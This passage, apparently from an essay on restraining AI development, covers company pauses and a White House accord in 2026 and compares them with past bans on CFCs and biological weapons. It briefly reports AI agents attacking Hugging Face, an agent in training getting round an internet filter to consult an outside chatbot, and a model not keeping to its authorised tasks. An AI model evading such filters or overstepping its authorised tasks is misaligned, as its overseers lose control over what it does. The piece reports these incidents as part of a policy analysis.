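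AI employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

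On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

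OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got round a filter meant to restrict its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported.

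The companies lost time and money through these pauses, but the pauses fall far short of what Joy wanted. The companies chose when to stop, will choose when to restart, and intend to continue once they have better safeguards. The pauses are closer to the one biologists accepted in the 1970s. Amodei's evaluators would address Joy's problem of inspecting private companies, because people working inside can see training records that an outside inspector would miss. The evaluators' value will depend on whether they can publish what they find.

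On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. CBS News reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI and had recently said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Joy had complained in 2000 that the world was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

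### When restraint works

Restraint has worked best when a few producers could be held to it, outsiders could check compliance, most people agreed about the danger, and buyers had alternatives. The treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damaged the ozone layer, met nearly all these conditions. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 settled most doubts about the danger, and the companies could sell other chemicals instead. Countries agreed on limits in 1987 and have since ended nearly all production. In 2018, scientists noticed from gas in the air that somebody was making one of the CFCs again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

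| | Few producers? | Can outsiders see violations? | Agreed danger? | Substitute? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes, other chemicals | Production nearly ended |
| Biological weapons | Yes, at first | Seldom | Yes | For nuclear powers | A treaty, with massive Soviet cheating |
| Free-living replicators | None yet | Probably not early | Mostly | Yes, fixed factories | Voluntary guidelines |
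| The most capable AI | Yes | Buildings, but not the training inside | No | Partly | Short pauses and a voluntary accord |

Free-living replicators would be a good candidate for a ban if anyone came close to building them, because manufacturers could do without them. The ban's weak point would be secret work, as it was with the ban on biological weapons. A ban on all molecular manufacturing would be much harder to maintain, because there would be no substitute for the banned products.

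AI development is easier to restrain in some ways. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and the data centres they use are too large to hide. But a satellite image cannot show whether a data centre is being used to train a dangerous agent or to answer customers' questions. A company that pauses can keep selling its existing models, which reduces the loss of income, but it may still lose its lead. Drexler's limited AI services could substitute for more independent agents in some jobs if customers accepted them.

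The condition most clearly missing for AI is agreement about the danger. Some company heads want to slow down, others don't, and the American president doesn't want to force them to. A pause in one country would also leave its companies worrying about foreign rivals, as Joy's critics had warned. Axios reported that in late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue talks about the most powerful systems, with the next exchange due by November.
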